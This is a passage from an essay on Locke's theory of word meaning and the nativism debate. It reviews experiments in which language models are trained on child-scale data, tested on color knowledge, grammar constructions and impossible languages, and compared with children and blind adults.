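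Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) report results in *EgoBabyVLM* that are harder to reconcile with Locke. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from infants' cameras, far more than Vong and colleagues had. On a test of matching words and sentences to pictures, where chance is 50 percent, the models scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs, so they could learn from pairing if the pairs were good enough.

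Mismatched pairs alone may not explain the failure. When Lin and colleagues scrambled three-quarters of the captions, the better model still scored 61.2 percent. Captions also describe their pictures in full, whereas a parent at home may say only "your bottle".

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differed. Vong and colleagues' model scored well on common words and on frames from the home where it had learned them. Lin and colleagues tested both common and rare words, and used new pictures, some of them cartoons. Their test also included grammar, though the better model scored no higher on words alone (53.4 percent). The results suggest that pairing lets a model recognize the ball in one child's home, but does not yet reliably teach it the general word "ball". Children do learn general words from this kind of experience. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may need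 to use pointing and gaze, and to connect speech with events a little before or after it.

### Learning the sound of a word without its meaning

The models in *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) were trained on far more data from each child and have attracted attention as a simulation of early language learning. The data came from recordings made in children's homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly their first thousand days. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eight children, using clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts of between 6 and 27 million words. *Science* had published the study by early November 2026, according to Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) on the Russian science site N+1.

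The model received sound but no pictures. One part of it learned to sort speech into 512 kinds of unit, each covering 20 milliseconds, and another part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted the sounds across at least 90 percent of the word's length at least 15 times. By that standard, the models learned thousands of words. Their progress through a standard list of 649 early words followed each child's with an average timing error of 22 days.

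Some of that agreement was built in, because Raviv and colleagues based each model's learning speed partly on the age at which the child reached certain vocabulary milestones. Their findings about what the learning required are more independent. About 25 to 30 exposures were enough, but with a tenth of the daily speech, the model of one child learned none of the listed words in two years. It also learned poorly without replay, which repeated earlier speech at the end of each simulated day, as sleep may do for a child.

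These models learned which sounds belong together, as children must. Vong and colleagues' model did not have to, because it was given transcripts. But a parent marks "ball" on the checklist when they think the child understands it. The model counts as knowing the word if it can predict how the word will finish, so in Locke's terms it has learned "ball" only as a parrot would.

### What people blind from birth know about color

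Psychologists have since studied the question raised by Locke's trumpet anecdote. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed Kelli, a girl who had been blind from infancy. At about three, she already understood "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When told to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds turned up their faces. She later used color words too. She knew that they apply to physical objects and not to things like ideas, and that she had to ask a sighted person what color an object was.

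In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and color. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially about everything except color.

Locke's distinction between the statue and the picture doesn't seem to fully explain this pattern. On his account, touch supplies the simple ideas of shape and texture, so words can describe those features even for animals that nobody in the study had handled. But the sighted participants found color the easiest of these features to put into words. Anyone can learn that elephants are gray by hearing it, without having any idea of gray, and Locke's theory gives no reason why blind people should not remember such facts. The researchers think that blind people mostly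 work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works for shape and texture: someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it probably has fur. It works badly for color, which varies a good deal among related animals.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), studied what blind and sighted adults understand about why things have the colors they do. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but just as likely to judge that two bananas, or two stop signs, will share a color and that two cars may not. Both groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects and gave similar explanations. So people who have never seen a color can understand why a stop sign needs a particular one, whereas the blind man in Locke's story could only compare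 a color to a sound.

### Color from text alone

A blind person still has touch, hearing, taste and smell, and can use ideas from those senses to understand a description. A language model trained only on text has none of these senses. Locke's rule implies that no definition could convey any meaning to such a model.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, measured what language models learn about color. They compared the distances between color words inside the models with the distances between the same colors in a standard color space, where distance corresponds to how different two colors look to people. The two structures are similar if "orange" lies nearer to "red" than to "blue" in both, and similar relations hold across the other color words. The correspondence was well above chance, and closer for warm colors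 than for cool ones.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli, given only written descriptions or codes. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. The researchers could reconstruct the color wheel, in which violet leads back to red, from the models' ratings alone.

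Language models match people less well on aspects of word meaning that depend more on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two large surveys of people. The models came closest to people on scales that had little to do with any one sense, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word's meaning is. They were less close on how much people experience the thing by sight, touch, hearing, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and least close on how much people use the hands, mouth, legs or other body parts to deal with it.

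Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on the scales related to vision. This fits Locke's view that the missing sense supplies what words leave out, but those models differed from the others in other ways too. Marjieh and colleagues found no special advantage on color for GPT-4, the only model they tested that had also learned from images. Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, testing the same language encoders before and after training with pictures. One encoder that had learned only from the text of photo captions scored 81.4 percent on tests of meaning, including a test of visible properties, and its score was the same after training with the photographs. Either the captions already contained what the test measured, or this way of combining words and pictures doesn't teach it to the encoder. Xu and colleagues tested models that are now several generations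 old, so the gap they measured may have changed.

### Whether a map of the colors is an idea of color

These results can be read as showing that relations among words convey much of what Locke thought only the senses could. He said that a definition of redness can no more produce the idea than the sound "red" can (III.iv.11). Yet from language alone, a blind person can learn what colors are for and which things share them, and a model can learn which colors resemble each other. Locke's blind man, who said scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, gave a better answer than Locke allowed. Scarlet stands out among colors somewhat as a trumpet does among instruments, and a blind man who knew that had learned something true about scarlet.

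A defender of Locke could reply that his idea of scarlet is how scarlet looks, which a map of similarities leaves out. Someone could learn every fact of this kind, such as that scarlet is close to crimson and far from green, and still not know what any of these colors looks like. Pitches can also be near or far from one another, so such relations are not specific to color. All the tests described here, on people and on models, measure relations or facts. So a perfect score would not show that a blind person or a model had Locke's idea of scarlet, and the models' poorer scores on the senses do not show that they lack it.

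I think this evidence weakens Locke's claim about the word, though not his claim about the idea. He held that a person without the idea "can never come to know the signification" of its name, but that follows only because he assumed that a word signifies an idea in the speaker's mind. By any ordinary standard, a blind woman who uses "red" correctly, reasons well about red things and knows whom to ask about them understands a good deal of what the word means. Locke could say that she instead has a complex idea of some quality in objects that other people detect with their eyes. But then she and her sighted friends mean different things by "red" and yet can talk about it for years without trouble.

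The results threaten Locke's account of words more than they threaten empiricism. The models learned about color from text written mostly by people who could see, so the information originally came from experience. Locke expected language to pass on knowledge in this way, but only to someone who already had the simple ideas. His theory does not adequately describe a system that has none. He says at III.ii.7 that words with no ideas behind them are "so much insignificant noise", like a parrot's. But the models can place orange between red and yellow, which a parrot that has learned to say "orange" cannot do.

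## Learning grammar from as much language as a child hears

The language models that place orange between red and yellow were trained on far more words than any child hears. This difference matters a lot for grammar, because the nativist argument is about how much grammar a learner can pick up from a limited amount of language.

### How many words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five vary widely. Betty Hart and Todd Risley's 1992 study of American families implies 15 to 55 million. All-day recordings that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues analyzed in 2017 imply 10 to 35 million, and the psychologist Michael Frank estimates 6 to 60 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, by Xiulin Yang, Arianna Bisazza, Nathan Schneider and Ethan Wilcox, compares these estimates and uses 10 million as a low figure, 30 million as a middle one and 50 million as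 a high one.

Ten trillion tokens is a modest training set for a large model today, and it is 200,000 times the high figure and a million times the low one. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Popular accounts sometimes give a smaller gap. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a trillion words as 1,000 times what an average 13-year-old has experienced. But a child who hears seven million words a year has heard 91 million by age 13, which makes the ratio about 11,000.

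King says that people acquire language despite a poverty of stimulus, while large models acquire it because of a richness of stimulus. This difference weakens large models as evidence, as questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" show. At the rate MacWhinney found, a child may hear one or two such questions by the age of five, while a model trained on ten trillion words would get more than 600,000. If the model then handles them correctly, nobody can tell whether it could have learned to do so from two examples, or from none.

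### The BabyLM Challenge

The obvious remedy is to train a model on less text. Since 2023, a competition called the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. Wilcox et al. (2025), who ran it, describe the limit as the amount of language available to a typical human learner. The 100-million-word limit is closer to what a 13-year-old in a talkative family has heard than to what a preschooler has heard. The organizers also had practical reasons for limiting the data. A small training set is easier to check for quality, and small models are cheap to train, so more research groups can take part and try ideas that may fail.

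The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competition's results preliminary and says they "offer encouragement both to empiricists and to nativists". The work of 2025, when the third round ended with a workshop in Suzhou, fits that description. Some entries showed that a model can do well on general tests of grammar with much less text than engineers had assumed it needed. But Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text and found, using a stricter test than choosing between two sentences, that the models had failed to learn two of the restrictions on English questions discussed below.

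Almost all of this work is on English, although universal grammar is supposed to cover every human language. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces that the 2026 round is multilingual, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition for Chinese that began the same year.

Bazin and colleagues want the competition to continue but conclude that it rests on unsettled assumptions. Researchers disagree about what a realistic corpus for a child would contain and about how well, if at all, the standard tests measure knowledge of syntax. The doubt about the tests matters for the most thorough study so far.

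### Taking the examples out

Even a corpus of only 10 million words may contain the questions that nativists say children hardly hear, so researchers delete them. They choose a construction, decide which sentences would count as direct evidence for it, remove those sentences from the corpus, train a model on the rest, and test it on the construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an ablation experiment. If the model succeeds, the deleted sentences were not necessary for learning the construction, at least for a learner of that kind. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald used this method in 2024 on phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models could learn this odd pattern from more common ones related to it.

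Yang and colleagues applied it to four constructions that nativists have long used as examples. They made training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, of which about three-quarters was transcribed speech. The smallest contained 4 million words from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children. Film subtitles, British speech and American telephone calls supplied another 3.5 million. The rest was simple written English, including a million words from TinyStories, a collection of short stories that an AI system wrote. This is slightly awkward, since that system had learned from far more text than a child hears.

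The constructions are easiest to explain from the test sentences:

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
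| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. "After seeing Jack" is an island, so English speakers can't ask about Jack by putting "who" at the front of the sentence. Binding concerns words like "herself", which must refer to something in their own clause. The last row is about a contraction. English speakers can turn "Who do you want to kiss?" into "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they don't contract "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person who would laugh.

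Only question formation and binding have direct evidence to remove. For questions, the researchers used a grammar-parsing program to find and delete every question whose subject contains a clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" For binding, they deleted sentences in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a word ending in "-self" or "-selves". They designed both filters to remove too much rather than too little. The question filter removed 0.22 percent of sentences, far more than MacWhinney's search would suggest, partly because it was broad and partly because the corpus included books and films. To check the result, they read 1,000 suspicious sentences for each construction. None of the questions was direct evidence, but six of the reflexive sentences were.

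They then trained three copies each of an LSTM and a transformer with the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. As a baseline they added a 5-gram model, which is not a neural network. It predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often such sequences occurred in training. The test had nine kinds of minimal pair, because some constructions have several varieties, and 500 pairs of each kind.

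Even with a corpus of the right size, the training differs from a child's experience. Under the settings used, a transformer could go through the smallest training set about a hundred times before stopping, while a child hears most sentences once.

### The scores

Here are the percentages of pairs on which the models preferred the grammatical sentence. A model that guessed would score 50.

| Construction | Transformer, 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | 5-gram, 10M |
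|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

Unlike the smaller training sets, the one in the 100-million-word column is unfiltered and mostly written text, so the jump from 50 to 100 million words is not an effect of quantity alone.

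At 10 million words, all four transformer scores are above chance by a statistically significant margin. Yang and colleagues take this as a challenge to the assumption that a learner without innate syntax could make no progress with so little data. But some of the differences are very small. A score of 52.8 percent on binding means the model got 528 pairs right per thousand, when guessing would get about 500.

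The transformers improve on three of the four constructions as the training set grows, apart from a dip for "wanna" at 30 million words, where the three copies differed a lot. On question formation, the construction Chomsky made famous, they get slightly worse at every step, and at 100 million words they are no longer reliably better than guessing. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, transformers that learned to predict whole sentences of a small artificial language chose the right auxiliary about 75 percent of the time. The same objective produced almost no such learning when the training text was closer to what children hear.

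LSTMs did even worse on questions, falling from 53.4 percent at 10 million words to 45.8 percent at 50 million, which is below chance. But they did better than the transformers on islands, scoring 82.9 percent against 72.2 percent at 50 million words.

### What counting word sequences can achieve

The last column of the table gives a reason to doubt that these scores are evidence of grammar. With 10 million words of training data, the 5-gram model scores higher than the transformer on question formation and equals it on "wanna". It cannot be following the structural rule for questions. In "Will the man who did read the book leave?", the word "leave" belongs with "will", eight words earlier, but the 5-gram model predicts "leave" from only the four words before it, "did read the book". It must be scoring well because some short word sequences happen to be more common in the grammatical sentences.

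This model's scores on "wanna" show how little such success can mean. It scored 74.6 percent when trained on the filtered 50-million-word corpus, but only 5.8 percent with the deleted sentences restored, a change to less than 0.3 percent of the corpus. The drop cannot reflect a loss of grammar, because the model has none. The two sentences in a "wanna" pair sometimes differ only in the question word, so small changes in how often "who" and "when" appear with certain words can greatly change the score.

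Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and compared the models' order of learning with that of 54 Hebrew-speaking children. Children produce simple sentences first, then questions, then sentences with relative clauses. On matching tests of subject-verb agreement, 46 of the 48 models followed the same order; about eight would have done so by chance. But the tests included sentences like "The cat of the lady is hungry", where a model can get the verb right by matching it to the nearest noun, "lady", instead of the subject, "cat". On sentences where the nearest noun gives the wrong verb, the models did no better than chance with relative clauses, so they had reached the third stage by using this shortcut.

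Yang and colleagues publish scores for each variety of test sentence, so their results can be checked in the same way. On the variety of binding sentence shown in the table above ("The boy said the girl likes herself"), the transformers improve from 61.0 percent at 10 million words to 79.9 at 50 million, while the 5-gram model stays below chance. The transformers have therefore learned something that counting short sequences does not provide. But a learner that matched "herself" to the nearest noun would also get this sentence right. In about half of the sentence patterns in the other variety, a noun of the wrong gender comes between the reflexive and the noun it refers to, as in "The girl said the man who helped the woman likes himself." A nearest-noun learner would score about 50 percent on this variety, and the transformers score 50.3. After filtering, most of the sentences left in the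 corpus were like "She hurt herself", which fits both the nearest-noun rule and the correct one, and the transformers seem, from these scores, to have learned the nearest-noun rule.

For islands, scores varied even more between kinds of sentence pair. At 10 million words the transformers scored 93.7 percent on pairs such as "What did the girl see that he likes?" against "What did the girl see whether he likes?", and 73.5 percent on the kind with "after seeing Jack". On a third kind they scored 37.4 percent, so they usually chose the wrong sentence, "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", over "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" The 5-gram model's scores fell in the same order, from 76.8 to 72.4 to 25.6 percent. The wrong sentence in the Ruth pair seems to contain more natural short sequences of words, and the transformers had apparently not learned enough to choose the correct sentence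 anyway.

The strongest evidence for the transformers comes from sentences of the "after seeing Jack" kind. On these they start level with the 5-gram model, but by 50 million words they reach 91.3 percent, compared with its 82.0. They are making good use of more than four words of context, but they may not have learned the rule that English speakers have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the nativist argument concerns what people know, and that a model may sort sentences correctly without having learned the same thing.

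### Different text, and the examples put back

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared the filtered training sets with two alternatives. In one they restored the direct evidence at its natural rate, and in the other they used Wikipedia, where sentences average 23 words instead of seven.

Restoring the evidence made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformers' score rose from 53.8 to 54.1 percent on question formation and fell from 65.1 to 62.1 on binding. This may support empiricism, since the rare examples were not needed, but it also counts against it, because these models did badly on questions even with thousands of relevant examples, while a child who hears one or two does well. The researchers suggest that the deleted questions were also among the most complicated sentences in the corpus, so removing them made the rest easier to learn from.

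"Wanna" appears in only about one in 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, and transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 25.6 percent. The published GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, scored only 43.6 percent. For this construction, the kind of language a model learned from mattered more than the amount.

In Yang and colleagues' results, both kinds of neural network did better on question formation after training on Wikipedia than after training on child-directed text, at every size, although the researchers write that child-directed text was better for this too. The transformers scored between 58.7 and 61.0 percent, with no upward trend there either. Wikipedia's longer sentences, with more clauses, may give a model more to learn from.

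### Children on the same constructions

Older studies of children provide figures for some of these constructions. They can be put beside the transformers trained on 50 million words, the high estimate for a five-year-old:

| Construction | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 50M words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands ("after seeing Jack") | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 91.3% |
| Islands ("Ruth who helped") | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) | 41.6% |
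| Question formation | 38% (3 to 4½) | 80% (4½ to nearly 6) | 53.8% |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 65.1% |

On three of the four rows, the older children are well ahead of the transformers and improve faster. On binding, the transformers match four-year-olds with about 10 million words, but they are still at 73.1 percent after 100 million, while children get close to 90 percent by age six.

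Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because the children and the models did different tasks. Some children asked questions aloud, and others acted out what they had heard with toys. The models only had to pick one of two finished sentences, which gave them a 50 percent chance of being right by luck. A child who has to produce a whole sentence has no such chance and can go wrong in many ways. So the first row does not show that a transformer has learned more about islands than a four-year-old has.

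The children's percentages for questions understate how well they did on the point in dispute. The figures come from Crain and Nakayama's experiment, where the children made other kinds of mistakes, such as saying the auxiliary twice. A transformer gets a pair wrong by preferring a type of string that no child in the experiment said, and the transformers did this on almost half of the pairs.

### Questions with two gaps

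Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested several neural networks on how question words work in English, including islands. They concluded that the networks learned enough to undermine the claim that children need innate help with this part of grammar. In reply, the linguists Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tried two harder cases in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024). They think that neural networks give the nativist argument new support.

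In "Which letter did you burn?", the object of "burn" is "which letter", so nothing follows the verb. Linguists call the empty place a gap. Normally a gap cannot occur inside an island such as "without reading", so "Which letter did you burn the envelope without reading?" is unacceptable. But "Which letter did you burn without reading?" is fine, although "reading" has a gap after it too. The gap after "burn" makes the second gap acceptable, so linguists call the second one a parasitic gap. Something similar happens with "and", in what linguists call across-the-board movement. Speakers reject "What did Selim wash the car and Mary sell?" but accept "What did Selim wash and Mary sell?", where both halves have a gap.

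To handle these sentences, a learner has to learn both the ban on gaps in certain places and the condition that lifts it. A child rarely hears sentences in which the ban is lifted. Lan and colleagues found that networks trained on text with roughly as many words as a child hears did not come close to learning either pattern.

A network might fail because its training text contains too little evidence or because the network cannot represent the pattern. To find out which, the researchers added examples of both constructions to one model's training text, and the model improved considerably. Tel Aviv University's summary of the *Linguistic Inquiry* article, *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026), concludes, "albeit tentatively," that the natural text contained too little evidence, as nativists had said.

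*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) extended the test to eight models. All except LLaMA, a large model from Meta, preferred the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of pairs. Guessing would produce scores near 50 percent, so something in the sentences was pushing the models the wrong way, perhaps the same sort of short sequence that misled the transformers about Ruth. The quality of such test sentences is now disputed, and is the subject of *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025).

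*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on English parasitic gaps and strong on Norwegian ones, and that every model tested agreed well with the expected judgments. These results show that learning from text can produce the pattern, as LLaMA's success in the eight-model test already suggested. They do not refute Lan and colleagues' claim, which was about learning from as much language as a child hears.

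A better reply is that the experiment with added examples shows only that ordinary text was too poor for that network, while a nativist must show that it is too poor for any learner without inborn grammar. Also, if speakers become sure about parasitic gaps only after years of reading, a fair test would train the network on much more language than a five-year-old has heard.

### Why children need so much less

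In August 2026 *MIT Technology Review* asked researchers why infants learn language so much more efficiently than machines (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). One of them, Frank, said toddlers begin to produce real sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

Yang and colleagues did train the GPT-2 design on 30 million words, and it got 72 percent of the island pairs right. Both reports can be true, because saying something sensible takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that writes nonsense can still usually pick the grammatical sentence when it has to choose. But the scores show a gap in grammar too. The published GPT-2 reached 78.7 percent on question formation, close to the 80 percent of Crain and Nakayama's older children, though the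 comparison is loose. At six characters a word, its 40 gigabytes of training text come to nearly seven billion words, over a hundred times the highest estimate of what a five-year-old has heard. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored above 90 percent on all nine kinds of pair when the researchers asked it which sentence was grammatical. Networks can evidently learn these patterns from text, but how they could learn them from as little as a child hears is still an open question.

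Frank's 2023 article lists three candidate explanations, none of which is a grammar: children already have some concepts when they start learning language, they can perceive what people are talking about, and other people respond to them. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, similarly describes a proposal that children's advantage comes from how they learn from information rather than how much they get.

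Attempts to give models these advantages have had little success so far. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on dialogue nor rewards inspired by child development were enough. Sight cannot be essential, since blind children learn to talk. Extra information does not always help, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a child who attends to the surroundings as well as the words has more possible explanations to choose between and needs better ways of choosing them.

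A network without a built-in grammar can learn some grammar from as much language as a child hears. It learns a good deal about certain islands. Even when the direct evidence for reflexives is removed, it learns something about them that goes beyond short word sequences. It learns almost nothing about the questions that started the argument, and what it does learn takes more text than a child needs. Yang and colleagues see two possible reasons. The language children hear may contain more structure than current models can exploit, or children may have something that these models lack, which three biases the researchers built in did not consistently replace. An empiricist would welcome the first possibility, while the second would help the nativist only if what the models lack is specific to language.

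## Do neural networks learn languages that people cannot?

Human languages differ enormously, but linguists know of none that makes a sentence negative by adding a word after the third word, or forms a question by moving the fifth word. Nativists hold that universal grammar rules out such languages, so no child could acquire one in the ordinary way. If children could learn every pattern equally easily, they would pick up rules that count words from anyone who spoke that way, and the absence of such rules would need another explanation, such as history or the needs of communication.

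In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors used this argument against language models in the *New York Times*, writing that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Quanta Magazine (2025) remarks that this complaint sounds contradictory at first, because it amounts to saying the models learn too well. The only experiment Chomsky and his co-authors cited was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, whose recurrent networks matched verbs to subjects accurately even after training on partly reversed sentences and other unnatural text.

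### A dozen ways to spoil English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by turning English into a set of impossible languages, invented languages with rules that no human language is thought to have. Here are three of them:

| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| English | | He cleans his very messy bookshelf |
| Reversed | Put the words in the opposite order | Bookshelf messy very his cleans he |
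| Shuffled by length | Scramble all sentences of the same length in the same way | Very he bookshelf his cleans messy |
| Word hop | Remove the verb's ending and put a marker (S for singular, P for plural) four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

The examples in the table use whole words for readability, but the researchers moved tokens, which can be parts of words. Their tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into three tokens. In other versions, they shuffled all the tokens in each sentence at random, shuffled tokens only within windows of three, five or ten, or put all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones.

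They trained GPT-2 models from random weights on each language, five copies at a time, using the BabyLM text. Throughout training they measured perplexity on 10,000 sentences that the models had not seen:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If the models learned all languages equally well, their perplexities should have fallen at the same rate and to the same level.

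Every altered language was harder to learn than the version of English the researchers compared it with. Random shuffling had the largest effect, followed by shuffling by length and then by shuffling within windows, where wider windows had a larger effect. But the models learned reversed English almost as well as English, and the differences for the hop languages were very small.

Kallini and colleagues therefore measured how much probability the models assigned to the S or P at the right place in the hop languages. The models did best when the marker came directly after the verb. They also learned to predict it four words later, though less reliably. Counting four tokens was easier for them than counting four words, presumably because a model receives its text as tokens. GPT-2 can therefore learn a counting rule and has at most a weak bias against one, whereas Chomsky proposed a hard limit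 for children.

### When a language is hard for any learner

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that models' difficulty with some impossible languages proves very little. A randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn. Shuffling by length produces a different scrambled language for each sentence length, and learning many languages is unsurprisingly harder than learning one. They add that every learner must do badly on something, according to the no-free-lunch theorems, so a model's failure to learn a language well is uninformative. But if a model learns an impossible language well, that shows it does not learn as people do.

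A short calculation supports their point about random shuffling. The probability of a two-word sentence is the same whichever word a predictor starts from:

P(dogs) × P(bark, given dogs) = P(bark) × P(dogs, given bark)

The same holds for longer sentences and for any reordering that can be undone. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on reversed English, or on English shuffled by length, as on ordinary English. Random shuffling can't be undone, and it adds uncertainty that no learner can remove, not even a child with a complete universal grammar. Six different words have 720 possible orders. If the words alone would normally determine their order, having to guess it multiplies the perplexity per word by the sixth root of 720, about three.

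By this reasoning, the models' trouble with the reversible languages comes from the models, but a general preference for simple rules could explain it without anything specific to grammar. With limited text, a learner with that preference will do worse on a language that has a separate word order for every sentence length, and Chomsky never denied that complicated things are harder to learn.

Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, replied in April 2026. They say that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe that study as finding only two languages harder than English, when all the altered languages were harder. The results do show this, though several of the differences were small, as Bowers and Mitchell say.

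The small differences matter most because they concern the languages with the simplest rules. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) later found much larger differences. Its GPT-2 models reached a loss of 0.83 on English, 1.63 on a version with a counting rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed English. But the study trained only one model on each language, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between training runs.

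### The same test in nine languages

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, October 2025) repeated the test beyond English, using English, Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The group included Chemla and Katzir, who with Lan had argued that neural network results on questions with two gaps support the nativists. They took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language, altered the text in six ways, and trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on every version, which gave them 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible one.

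For each pair, they subtracted the altered language's perplexity from the real language's at regular points in training and averaged the differences. A negative average meant that the real language was easier.

| Alteration | Chomsky's sentence, altered | Real language easier |
|---|---|---|
| Swap neighboring words | Green colorless sleep ideas furiously | 8 of 9 |
| Swap the first and third words | Ideas green colorless sleep furiously | 2 of 9 |
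| Reverse the sentence | Furiously sleep ideas green colorless | 2 of 9 |
| The other three together | | 16 of 27 |

The other three alterations were shuffling by length, reversing the sentence from a random point onward, and placing a marker three tokens after each verb. Overall, the real language was easier in 28 of the 54 pairs. A fair coin tossed 54 times would land at least this far from an even split about 89 percent of the time. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not share the inborn human biases that nativists believe limit what languages can be like.

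Their count gives tiny and large differences equal weight, and in most pairs the two learning curves were almost identical. Perplexity is also not very sensitive to some of these alterations. Most Wikipedia sentences are much longer than three words, so swapping the first and third words disturbs only the start of a sentence. A model could predict the words there much less well and still have nearly the same average perplexity.

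Ziv and colleagues also compared all the real languages with all the altered ones. Russian and Italian, along with their altered versions, had higher perplexities than every version of the other seven languages. The researchers take this as further evidence that GPT-2 does not separate possible from impossible languages. I find it weaker evidence than the paired comparisons, because the tokenizer kept words whole, which the researchers acknowledge may have put languages with many word forms at a disadvantage. A gap between Russian and English may therefore have more to do with word endings than with which languages a model can learn.

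The two teams also used different text, tokenizers and training settings. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the results, but they argue that an explanation of human language should not depend on them. That seems fair. If ease of learning is supposed to explain why no known language has counting rules, networks should prefer languages without those rules even when the tokenizer changes. But Ziv and colleagues' own failure to find a preference may also depend on the tokenizer.

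*Anything Goes?* (2025) reported a more favorable result for the models. Across 12 languages from four families, GPT-2 could largely tell each real language from its impossible counterparts, though it did not perfectly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Together, the experiments show some preference for real languages under some conditions, but no boundary between real and impossible languages.

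It is also unclear which languages people cannot learn. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) agrees that no known language uses counting rules, but says that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in grammar. It calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of their languages arbitrary. Reversed English is a particularly doubtful case. In "Bookshelf messy very his cleans he", the words of the object stay together, and the object-verb-subject order exists in a few human languages. Ziv and colleagues accept that full reversal does not directly conflict with grouping words into phrases, but they count it as impossible because it disrupts other things, such as how pronouns relate to the nouns they refer to.

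### What people did with impossible rules

Both sides appeal to the same experiment on people, which Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues published in 2003. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that used the same vocabulary but that no human language would have. One of the invented rules put the Italian word for "no" after the third word of a sentence. The participants judged sentences while a scanner recorded their brain activity. As they learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a brain region long associated with grammar. It did not increase in this way as they learned the invented rules.

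Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, cite the scans as evidence that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. They say language models cannot make this distinction and are therefore useless for linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald instead cite the participants' answers, which show that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. It is therefore not clear that people learn only possible languages either.

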